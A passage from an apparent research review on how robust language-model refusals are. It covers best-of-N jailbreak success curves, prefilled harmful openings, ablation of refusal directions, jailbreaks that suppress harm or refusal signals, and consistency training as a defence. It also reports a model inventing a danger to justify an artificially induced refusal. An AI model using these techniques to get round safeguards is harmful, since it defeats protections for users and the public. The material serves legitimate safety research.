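Some requests succeed at the first attempt, and others still fail after hundreds. Researchers therefore plot a success curve of the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after n attempts. Line 4 of the argument from reversal is that the refusals did not come from a stable value. Whether a success curve supports that claim depends on what explains the curve's shape, and much of the shape follows from arithmetic alone.

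### One request and many

If each attempt at a request has an independent probability p of success, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

S(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, the probability that all n attempts fail is close to e^(−pn), so it falls exponentially with n. It is about 37% after 1/p attempts, 14% after 2/p and 5% after 3/p.

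The success rate on a test set is an average over requests with very different values of p. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for a set of three requests.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63 | 0.1 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 67 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 88 |

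No single value of p could produce the last column. If all three requests had the average p of 3.4%, the set's success rate would be 97% after 100 attempts instead of 37%. The success rate after one attempt depends almost entirely on the easiest request, and any rise after 10,000 attempts depends on the hardest.

The success rate after n attempts is roughly the share of requests whose p is above 1/n. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates of 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000 therefore mean that about four in ten requests had a p above 1 in 100, and about two in ten had a p below 1 in 10,000. The 78% describes the mix of requests in the test, and the individual refusals could differ in strength by a factor of thousands.

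### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, which is odd if failure falls exponentially on each request. To explain this, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that the decline was exponential on each of the 159 requests, so the slower overall decline must come from the way p varies between requests.

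Let f(p) describe how common each value of p is. The share of requests still unbroken after n attempts is

U(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp

When n is large, requests with a sizeable p have nearly all succeeded already. Only the shape of f near zero matters, and e^(−pn) can stand in for (1 − p)^n. Suppose that f(p) is close to C p^(b−1) there, for some positive constants C and b. Substituting u = pn gives

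U(n) ≈ C ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−pn) dp = C n^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

The last integral doesn't depend on n, so the unbroken share is proportional to n^(−b), which is a power law. (Once nearly all requests have succeeded, the unbroken share almost equals the negative logarithm of the success rate, the quantity that Hughes and colleagues plotted.)

A smaller b means that more of the requests have success rates near zero. Making ten times as many attempts leaves a tenth as many requests unbroken when b = 1, but half as many when b = 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law can arise only when success rates cluster near zero in this way. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a curve that rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the budget, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the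 rise in the average.

The same power law appears when small models with little or no refusal training repeatedly attempt mathematics problems. Their failures don't come from any objection to solving the problems. A power law therefore describes how difficulty varies across a set of tasks, and finding one in refusal data is not evidence for or against conviction.

### New wordings and new draws

So far each request has had a single p, but an attempt can change the wording, the random draw or both. Suppose every wording of a request succeeds 1% of the time in model A, while in model B one wording in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. The table shows the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts for different splits between new wordings and redraws.

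| How the 100 attempts are spent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wordings, one draw each | 63% | 63% |
| 10 wordings, ten draws each | 63% | 10% |
| 1 randomly chosen wording, 100 draws | 63% | 1% |

Someone who tried only new wordings could not tell the models apart, although they are about as different as two models with the same average can be. Success depends entirely on chance in model A and entirely on the wording in model B, where anyone who learns a wording that works can reuse it.

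Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a general formula for N wordings with M draws each. If p(r, w) is the probability that one draw succeeds for request r in wording w, then

S(N, M) = average over r of { 1 − [ average over w of (1 − p(r, w))^M ]^N }

A wording fails if all M of its draws fail. Averaging the probability of this over wordings gives the chance that a randomly chosen wording fails, and raising that average to the power N gives the chance that N randomly chosen wordings all fail. In model A the average is 0.99^M, so only the total number of attempts matters. In model B the average is 0.99 whatever M is, so extra draws of the same wording don't help.

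Repeating one randomly chosen wording M times is never more likely to succeed than trying a new random wording each time. If p is a wording's chance of success on one attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is the average of (1 − p)^M with repetition and (the average of 1 − p)^M with new wordings. By Jensen's inequality, the first is at least as large as the second. For more than one attempt, they are equal only if every wording has the same p, so the gap between them measures how much wording matters.

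This is why a reset and a rewording can't substitute for each other as tests. Resending a first message in a new conversation adds to M. Trying new versions once each adds to N. A hundred refusals of the same text would be strong evidence that a user of model A faces a very low p, but in model B they would say almost nothing about the next wording. (A reset that removes earlier turns changes the context, so in this formula it counts as a new wording.)

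Comparing repeated attempts with varied ones is fair only if the repeated text comes from the same pool as the variations. Hughes and colleagues repeated the plain request, which may well succeed less often than a typical garbled one. Some of the advantage they found for varied attempts could therefore come from garbling in general rather than from differences between garbled versions.

### Two barriers

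Real models fall between A and B, and Biroli tries to measure where. The paper borrows its model from the physics of particles escaping over a barrier:

p(r, w) = e^(−α − η/T)

or 1 if that comes out higher. Here α is a barrier that the request has in every wording, η is an additional barrier that varies from wording to wording, and T is the temperature. Five numbers describe a language model: how high the two barriers typically are, how much each varies between requests, and how closely they go together.

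Biroli fitted these numbers to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using harmful requests from AdvBench. For most of the "wordings", Biroli kept the text the same and added random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. A check with typing changes on one of the models gave different values but the same general form.

For a typical request, around 5% of attempts on Gemma 2 9B and 6% on Llama 3.1 8B counted as successes. But e^(−α), the success rate of the most favourable version, was about 7% for Gemma and 63% for Llama. On these figures, 100 redraws of one random version would produce at least one success about 97% of the time against Gemma and only 47% against Llama. Gemma is therefore fairly close to model A, while Llama is closer to model B.

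This evidence isn't enough to call Gemma's refusals better founded, because Biroli tuned the amount of noise separately for each model to get similar success rates. But the result shows that two nearly equal success rates can come from quite different mixtures of luck and sensitivity to the input.

### Three accounts of the curve

Researchers agree that a success curve averages over requests of unequal difficulty. They disagree about the hardest requests, which determine how far anyone can extrapolate from a few attempts to many.

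The simplest account keeps the power law. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that has the required shape near zero. Their estimator, SABER, finds the exponent b from a small number of attempts n and then predicts the unbroken share at a larger number N:

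U(N) = U(n) × (n/N)^b

If 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and b is 0.4, about 12% should be unbroken after 1,000. In tests with three kinds of attack on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 and was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A naive method, which assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, was wrong by 12.04 points. It fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed.

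Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. A model trained to write attack text beat random typing changes against GPT-4.1 mini when each had one attempt, but the typing changes were ahead by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the typing changes had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, report that a strong attack can bend the curve. When they added optimised adversarial text to the requests, the unbroken share for weaker models followed

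U(n) ≈ C n^(−ν) e^(−μn)

which starts as a power law and becomes exponential. The reason they give is that the power law needs some requests with p arbitrarily close to zero. If an attack lifts even the hardest request to a p of 0.001, then μ is about 0.001, and the exponential term takes over after a few thousand attempts. Llama 3.2 3B showed the bend, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, remained close to a power law under attack.

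Biroli disputes both accounts. In the barrier model, the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across requests, so nearly impossible requests are rarer than any power law implies. The exponent therefore rises with the number of attempts. On Qwen 2.5 7B it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. If it had stayed at 0.33, 22% of the requests unbroken at 30 attempts would remain unbroken at 3,000. The measured exponents imply about 6%.

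Biroli attributes the bend to the size of the test set. Any finite set contains a hardest request, and once that is the only one left, the average falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. This happens in the three-request example from about 10,000 attempts. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 AdvBench requests, larger subsets followed the predicted curve for longer, as they should if this explanation is right.

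Biroli's predictions were also more accurate. With fits to at most 100 attempts, its predictions of the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta distribution's were off by 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other. But SABER's own tests stopped at 1,000 attempts, and on the smaller Qwen model the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300, so the choice hardly matters for anyone planning a few hundred attempts.

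The finite-set explanation seems right for random perturbations, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. Biroli's framework excludes attacks that refine their text step by step, and the text that bent the curves of Halder and colleagues came from such attacks. Optimised text might give every request a minimum p. A finite test set always has a smallest p, so we can't tell from a bend alone whether the wider population has one too.

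### Errors that accumulate

Every point on these curves depends on a judge's verdicts, and counting a request as a success if any of many attempts succeeds magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as compliance, a model that never complies will appear to have complied with 63% of requests after 100 attempts, exactly as model A does, whether the attempts were redraws or new wordings.

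Biroli labelled 500 replies from the smaller Qwen model by hand and estimated that only 14% of those flagged by the study's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 checked replies flagged only by the main judge were harmful. Those requests determine the end of the curve, so the main judge was least accurate on the part that the three accounts disagree about. Even so, the exponent also kept rising under the stricter judge, from 0.13 to 0.65 over the same range on Qwen 2.5 7B.

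Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how widely success rates can vary with the scoring method. They sent each of 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at temperature 0.8. When any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, all 50 requests succeeded. The success rate was 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a model following detailed scoring instructions, and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers. With one attempt per request, none of the three automated methods found a success.

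Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses harmful replies with some probability instead of ruling them out. They leave open whether some of the extra successes are an artefact of sampling, because many random draws also produce incoherent replies that a judge may count as successes. The 42% makes it unlikely that incoherent replies explain all of the extra successes. But "suppression" adds little to the observation that p is above zero, which would also be true of the guard in the archive.

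Published success rates may measure different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a paper that compared an 89% success rate for one attack with 31% for another. The first rate counted a request as a success if any of 392 replies succeeded, while the second used a single reply. A request with a 0.01 chance of success on each reply (p = 0.01) would count as a success 98% of the time by the first method and 1% of the time by the second.

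They also found that the curve can change while the average p stays the same. On two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single reply remained near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, yet the rate for 49 replies climbed as temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically zero to slightly above it, and a slight chance per reply adds up over 49 replies. Higher temperature therefore weakened refusals when measured over 49 replies, but not when measured on a single reply.

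Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argued in May that a published success rate is a random variable, so another run of the same experiment could produce a different rate. In their tests on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one cut success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, but made no difference when the judge's temperature was 0. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack's success rate fell from 86% at a judge temperature of 0 to 32% at a temperature of 1. Changing the attack's seed moved most rates by up to 20 points and one by 50. Monteuuis et al. attribute part of this variation to their test set of only ten requests, where a changed result on one request moves the rate by ten points.

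Besides cleaning up benchmarks, their stricter rule can separate two models that look identical when someone tries each new wording once. If a wording has to succeed k times in a row, the share of wordings that pass is the average of p^k. With k = 10, one wording in 100 passes in model B and practically none in model A. In their experiments, however, the drop came entirely from the judge's randomness, so the results show more about the judges' consistency than the models'.

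### What a tiny probability leaves open

Even with a perfect judge, repeated failure can't show that a request will never succeed. If a request fails 10,000 times in a row, p is below about 0.0003 at the 95% confidence level, but it may or may not be zero. A given text can have a probability of exactly zero because many services discard the least likely tokens before each draw. Nguyen and colleagues' settings, for example, kept at most the 40 most likely. A plateau in the curve could therefore mean that the remaining requests can never succeed in that wording or that they need a million attempts.

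Suppose we know that a request for help building a bomb succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A model that recognises the harm in every version but mistakenly complies once in 10,000 draws would produce that rate. So would a model that refuses any message containing the word "bomb" and mistakenly complies equally often. As long as every version contains the word, each wording is equally likely to succeed on both models, so no choice of N and M will distinguish them.

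Redraws can expose some shallow refusals. If a refusal depends on a particular word, for example, typing the word in a way that disguises it will work every time. But neither redrawing nor rewording changes the considerations that bear on the decision. A success curve can therefore give evidence that a refusal doesn't rest on a stable value, by showing that an irrelevant detail greatly changes p, the probability of success, but it can't establish that the refusal does rest on one.

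The two bomb-refusing models would differ on harmless questions that mention bombs, like those in XSTest, but a success curve for harmful requests can't show that. The three requests in the first table might have asked for help opening a filing cabinet, opening a gun safe and building a bomb, in which case the model becomes harder to persuade as the harm grows, as it should. But they might equally have been requests of the same severity that contained one, two and three alarming words, and the curve would still pass through 3%, 54% and 67%.

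## What "shallow" means inside the network

When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can examine the calculations behind a refusal, which a success curve doesn't show. Many who have done so call refusals "shallow", but they don't all mean the same thing. Some mean that the decision is based on surface cues in the request. Others mean that safety training mostly changed the first few words of the reply, or that refusal depends on one simple signal inside the network.

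Each of these claims can be true without the others. A model that refuses any message containing the word "lock" is reacting to a surface cue, but it could still be able to stop itself at any point in a reply, and its refusals could depend on a hundred separate signals. Another model might consider carefully who owns the filing cabinet before it starts writing, then never reconsider. A third might consider ownership throughout the reply but pass the result through a single signal. Of the three, only the first clearly lacks a stable value, because it ignores everything relevant to whether it should refuse.

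### The first few words of the reply

The claim about first words comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which first circulated in 2024. A model gives a harmful answer only if it both begins one and carries on:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(carrying on, given that opening)

Suppose one model begins a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and always finishes it, while another begins a harmful answer once in 10 attempts but abandons it 99% of the time. Both give harmful answers 0.1% of the time. But if rewording the request makes both models begin a harmful answer every time, the first will always finish it and the second will finish it only 1% of the time.

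Qi and colleagues found that the chat models they tested were closer to the first kind. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and went through each answer token by token. At each step, they compared the chat model's probabilities for the next token with those of its base model (the network before it was trained to be a chatbot), using a standard measure of the difference:

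D = Σ_y P_chat(y) × log( P_chat(y) / P_base(y) )

For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, D was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

Two further tests support this. When the researchers made the base version of Llama 2 begin its replies with "I cannot fulfill", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 5.4%, so an opening alone could make a model without safety training look safe. When they started the chat model's reply with part of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time if given five tokens and 57% if given 40. The other 43% of replies were not harmful even with 40 tokens, so the training had probably affected more than the opening.

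Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model anything beyond shallow refusal. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. When a model learns from scores on its own replies, it soon stops producing harmful openings, so it is rarely penalised for what would have followed. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds that next-token prediction favours continuations consistent with the preceding text, which concentrates the changes from safety training on the early tokens.

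This shallowness may explain some of the refusals that disappear under resampling. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. The retrained model continued a harmful answer after its first 40 tokens 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. When the researchers sampled replies under many different settings, harmful answers fell from 55% to 11%. But the same retraining could also teach a model to interrupt itself whenever it has written the word "lock", so a model that can refuse late in a reply may still be relying on a surface cue.

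It is also unclear how much the first words of a reply matter in newer models, many of which write out their reasoning before they reply. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that a few tokens inserted at any point in a reply can change how safely the model continues, and treats the problem with openings as a special case of this.

Still, this is more than a matter of style. A person with a firm objection also usually decides at the start, but would probably stop on noticing that they were halfway through instructions for a bomb, because the harm is more obvious by then than it was in the request. A model that carries on is failing to respond to an obvious reason to stop, whatever caused its answer to open that way.

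### One signal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about a simple internal signal. The researchers compared the average internal activity of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model, they looked for a direction (a pattern in a layer's numbers, like the one for capitulation) that controlled refusal.

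"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" found a direction in the internal activations of every model it tested that controls refusal. When the researchers suppressed this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B then declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. The researchers had caused that refusal by adding the direction, so the danger of yoga can't have been the reason for it. Evidently, a model can produce an objection to fit a refusal already under way.

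A refusal that depends on one signal may still result from complex processing. The experiment shows where the decision to refuse passes through, but not how the model reached it. Similarly, cutting the nerve that carries a decision to a muscle stops the arm from moving, whether the person had deliberated for a week or was pulling away from a hot stove.

A result from Arditi and colleagues suggests that refusal depended on more than this signal. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4% when it had its default one, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The researchers suspect that the model could still follow instructions. If so, it must also have been able to tell which content was harmful.

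### Several components

Later work suggests that the signal is less simple. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal. *Refusal Steering* (2025) examined a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, larger than any that Arditi's team tested, and found that information about refusal was spread over many dimensions.

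*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some were about harm, while others were about missing information or things the model couldn't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet adding any one of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in form. One direction produced warnings about illegality, another short expressions of confusion, and another reminders that the model isn't human.

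At the strengths reported for all three models, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so their effects could not differ much. But the researchers saw much the same trade-off at weaker strengths. They also broke the directions into features and found that many kinds of refusal shared a core set, while other features were specific to a topic or style.

It is less clear how much the shared core explains. Joad and colleagues write that removing the direction for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, while 30–50% of the other kinds remained. But on their combined set of harmful requests, the same removal undid only 2–14% of refusals, depending on the model. These results are hard to reconcile, but in both, no direction for a single kind of refusal was responsible for every refusal.

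The components also appear at different depths. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) identifies two in Gemma 2 9B. One produces language about unsafe content, with an effect that emerges at layer 20. The other produces a more general deflection and has a detectable effect from layer 9. When the researchers suppressed the unsafe-content component at layer 31, the model switched from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. Late layers therefore seem to affect how the model words a refusal as well as whether it refuses.

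A simple signal inside the network doesn't guarantee a shallow refusal in the reply either, in real models as well as invented ones. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* also reports that how closely a model's internal state lines up with refusal directions doesn't predict how well the model withstands inserted tokens.

### Refusals before safety training

Even if safety training changed the network little, its refusals may also rest on what it had already learned. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as an exchange between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests.

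In two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat version's refusal direction also controlled refusals in the base version, so later training seems to have strengthened something already there. However, these base models' training text may have included chatbot replies. Readers of the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe material from Gemma 2's training text, and that the next generation of Qwen was trained partly on text generated by earlier Qwen models.

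The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a better test because nearly all its training text predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the requests, but often bluntly. When the researchers pushed it to refuse more, it often said it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the refusal direction from the base version didn't work. Kissane and colleagues later tried Pythia 12B, another older base model, which refused 13% of requests. Some tendency to refuse therefore probably comes from ordinary text, though chatbot replies may have given refusals their familiar form.

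Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a sharper break in OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish versions from many stages of training. The base model's nearest equivalent to a refusal direction had a similarity of 0.155 to the chat model's. That is about twice what chance would produce, so later training mostly built a new signal. But the model's representation of right and wrong was almost complete before that training began. Later training shifted it once, by about 40 degrees, and it did not change again.

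The amount that safety training changes is a poor guide to how much learning a refusal relies on, because a small change can make use of a lot that the model learned earlier. The base version of Llama 2 could already continue a reply that began with a refusal, so safety training could produce a complete refusal by changing little more than the opening. This would fit well with Marks and colleagues' account of training as selecting and refining a character.

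### Harm and refusal as separate signals

It matters more whether the refusal signal is connected to a judgement of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the two are distinct. They examined the network at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that tell the model to begin its reply.

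The researchers were most interested in the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. The model's internal representations of these requests grouped by harmfulness at the end of the user's message, but by whether the model would refuse them at the end of the input. The model could have changed its judgement of harm between the two points, so the researchers needed a test that would separate judging from refusing.

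Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model answers "No" when the request is about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so pushing a model to refuse the request didn't generally make it judge the request harmful. In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1.

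The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. In Reblitz-Richardson's version of the test, adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 14B. It also reversed 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, but that effect disappeared in a stricter comparison with random directions.

If the separation holds, models sometimes refuse requests that they represent as harmless, presumably because something else has triggered the refusal signal. A surface cue is an obvious candidate. *Refuse without Refusal* suggests that training on stock phrases may contribute, since models trained only on the reasons for refusing, without the standard apology, made fewer false refusals and remained safe. Models can also accept requests that they represent as harmful. When Zhao's team retrained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of harm hardly changed.

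### What feeds the signal

A signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests might still ignore much of what makes an action wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements. He copied parts of the network's activity from one request to the other, gradually including more of its representation of morality, and measured how much of the difference in judgement and in refusal transferred.

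In OLMo, the largest part he copied carried over 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction did at least as well for refusal, at 33%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals respond to harm and not to the broader moral understanding the network uses to make moral judgements. That would make its refusals narrow, but harm isn't a surface cue. A pharmacist who won't sell a lethal dose has to recognise the danger, even without a whole theory of right and wrong. In the filing cabinet case, though, the objection was about ownership, which a signal that responds only to danger could miss.

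The result is also uncertain. An interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test of harmful intent, so there was little refusal to explain. The harm direction accounts for only about a third of the effect on refusal, and wording could account for some of the rest.

Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the opposite result. Its moral representation carried over 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while a harm direction alone carried over 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing its refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas OLMo's barely changed. Arditi's team had found a single refusal direction in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Together, these results look a lot like the nerve, with a fairly broad judgement feeding one signal at the end.

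In OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the judgement can also change while the model is reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied the start of an analysis that made a harmless request look harmful, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. When the supplied text excused a harmful request, the model complied in 6 of 10. The samples are tiny, but the results are hard to explain if the model had decided before it began to reason.

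### A more charitable reading

The model's representation of the person asking can feed into the signal. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) varied this representation in Llama 2 13B while keeping the request the same, either by adding statements about the user to the prompt or by altering the representation directly inside the model.

Users' claims of good character mostly didn't make the model more willing to answer. Of the favourable descriptions, only "curious" clearly did, and the researchers speculate that the model treats self-praise as untrustworthy. Changing the model's internal representation of the user had a larger effect. Shifting it away from "selfish" raised the share of a set of disguised harmful requests that the model answered from 39% to about 52%. Pushing directly against refusal raised it only to about 42%, so shifting the representation of the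 user did something other than suppress refusals.

The researchers had the model describe what its internal representation of words in the request meant. When the model had certain impressions of the user, its descriptions became more charitable. Similarly, a model might take "open the cabinet" to mean recovering one's own papers if it thinks the user is the owner, and breaking in if it thinks the user is a burglar. The final signal could then work perfectly, because it was in effect responding to a different request.

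It can be reasonable for a model to consider who is likely to be asking, since that affects how the reply will be used. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, however, think that its willingness to answer dangerous questions shouldn't depend on this. The model's response was also not entirely reasonable, because shifting its picture of the user towards "altruistic" should have had much the same effect as shifting it away from "selfish", and it didn't. The human raters agreed only moderately about which replies counted as harmful, so small differences between descriptions may not mean much.

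### Misjudged, or answered anyway

When a reworded request gets past a refusal, the model may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and complied anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that refusal rates don't show which happened. A model that misses the harm needs more or better safety training data, while a model that recognises it needs a better connection between that judgement and its behaviour. The researchers tried to find out which applied to their own disguised requests by measuring recognition of harm inside the network, but they withdrew the attempt because the measurement wasn't reliable enough.

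We could tell them apart by comparing how strong the harm signal is on the reworded request and on the plain one.

| Harm signal after rewording | Refusal signal | Reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to the level of harmless requests | Falls | Complies | The model misjudged the request |
| Stays high | Falls | Complies | It judged the request harmful but didn't act on that |
| Stays high | Stays high | Complies | The refusal was lost during writing, perhaps through an unlucky opening |

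An experimenter would need two checks. The first is to reword harmless requests in the same way, because a signal that rises for any strange text isn't a judgement of harm. The second is to restore the harm signal artificially. If the refusal returns, the model probably complied because it hadn't judged the request harmful. Restoring the refusal signal would prove little, since that makes a model refuse harmless requests too.

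Both kinds of failure seem to occur. *HARC* (2026) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the harm signal and others the refusal signal, before the model starts writing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a detector based on the harm signal, which recognised 75% of the persuasive jailbreaks that had worked on a Qwen 2 model. So in most of those cases, the network contained the information that the request was harmful when the model complied. In the other quarter, the model may have misjudged the request or the detector may have made an error.

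A misjudgement is easier to reconcile with a stable value than a failure to act on a correct judgement. If a convincing forged pass fools the archive guard, he may still care about the archive as much as ever, but if he sees that the visitor has no pass and opens the door anyway, it is harder to say that he was deciding by the right consideration. The comparison is imperfect because a network can represent a fact without using it. Finding a harm signal shows that the information was available, but showing that the model used it requires altering the signal and seeing the refusal change.

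The same test could settle whether the random typing errors in the best-of-n experiments hid the harm or merely led to a compliant opening. Outside researchers could run it on the open Llama 3 models from those experiments. Only the companies that make Claude, GPT and Gemini have the access needed to run it on those models.

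## Ways of making refusals consistent

The companies with the access to run that test can also retrain their models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published training methods meant to stop a model's refusals from depending on how a user presents a request.

A consistent model should refuse about as often when only irrelevant details change, and more often when the case against helping gets stronger. The table gives the percentage of requests that four invented models refuse when a burglar asks how to open a filing cabinet and when its owner asks.

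| Model | Burglar, polite | Burglar, blunt | Owner, polite | Owner, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Helps everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reacts to tone | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Weighs ownership | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |

A test that varied only the tone would give the first two models perfect scores. If the test compared single replies, those models would score higher than the model that weighs ownership, because two of that model's replies to the burglar would disagree 9.5% of the time by chance.

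We therefore need two measurements. The first is how much the refusal rate changes when only the tone changes, which is 80 points for the third model and 0 for the others. The second is Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, which is 0.9 for the model whose refusals depend on ownership and 0 for the rest. A training method that reduces the effect of tone but lowers J has only made the model refuse or comply more indiscriminately.

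### Training on pairs of prompts

The most direct method uses pairs of prompts. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired a plain prompt with a "wrapped" one, which adds text that should not change the response, such as a role-play or the user's stated preference for a wrong answer. Models often respond well to the plain prompt but badly to the wrapped one, so the model's own reply to the plain prompt can serve as the training target for the wrapped one.

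They tried two variants on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. In bias-augmented consistency training, which they took from earlier work, the model first writes a reply *y* to the plain prompt. Training then adjusts the weights to make that same reply more probable after the wrapped prompt, by reducing

loss = −log P(y | wrapped prompt)

Their own variant, activation consistency training, ignores the replies and works on the numbers inside the network as it reads the prompt:

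loss = average over t and l of ‖ h(t, l, wrapped) − h₀(t, l, plain) ‖²

Here h is the list of numbers at token *t* and layer *l*, and h₀ is the corresponding list from the model before training. The average covers only the run of tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position disrupted the model's behaviour.

Before training anything this way, the researchers checked whether matching the activations would help. They copied activations from plain prompts into Gemma 2 2B while it processed questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. When they copied activations at only one layer, it did so 65% of the time.

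For refusals, they wrapped harmful requests in various jailbreaks and kept the pairs in which a model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table shows the percentage of requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The tests included some jailbreaks that were not in the training.

| Requests answered (%) | Before training | Trained on replies | Trained on activations |
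|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, wrapped (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Harmful, wrapped (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Harmless, written like a jailbreak (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Training on replies nearly eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the last row shows that the model also stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. A model that had learned to ignore the wrapping, as the researchers intended, would have kept answering them. This one probably learned, in part, to use the style as a new surface cue for refusing. Every training pair ended in a refusal, so nothing in the data discouraged this.

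Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples, a standard practice, would fix this. They also found milder settings that reduced helpfulness less but gave less protection.

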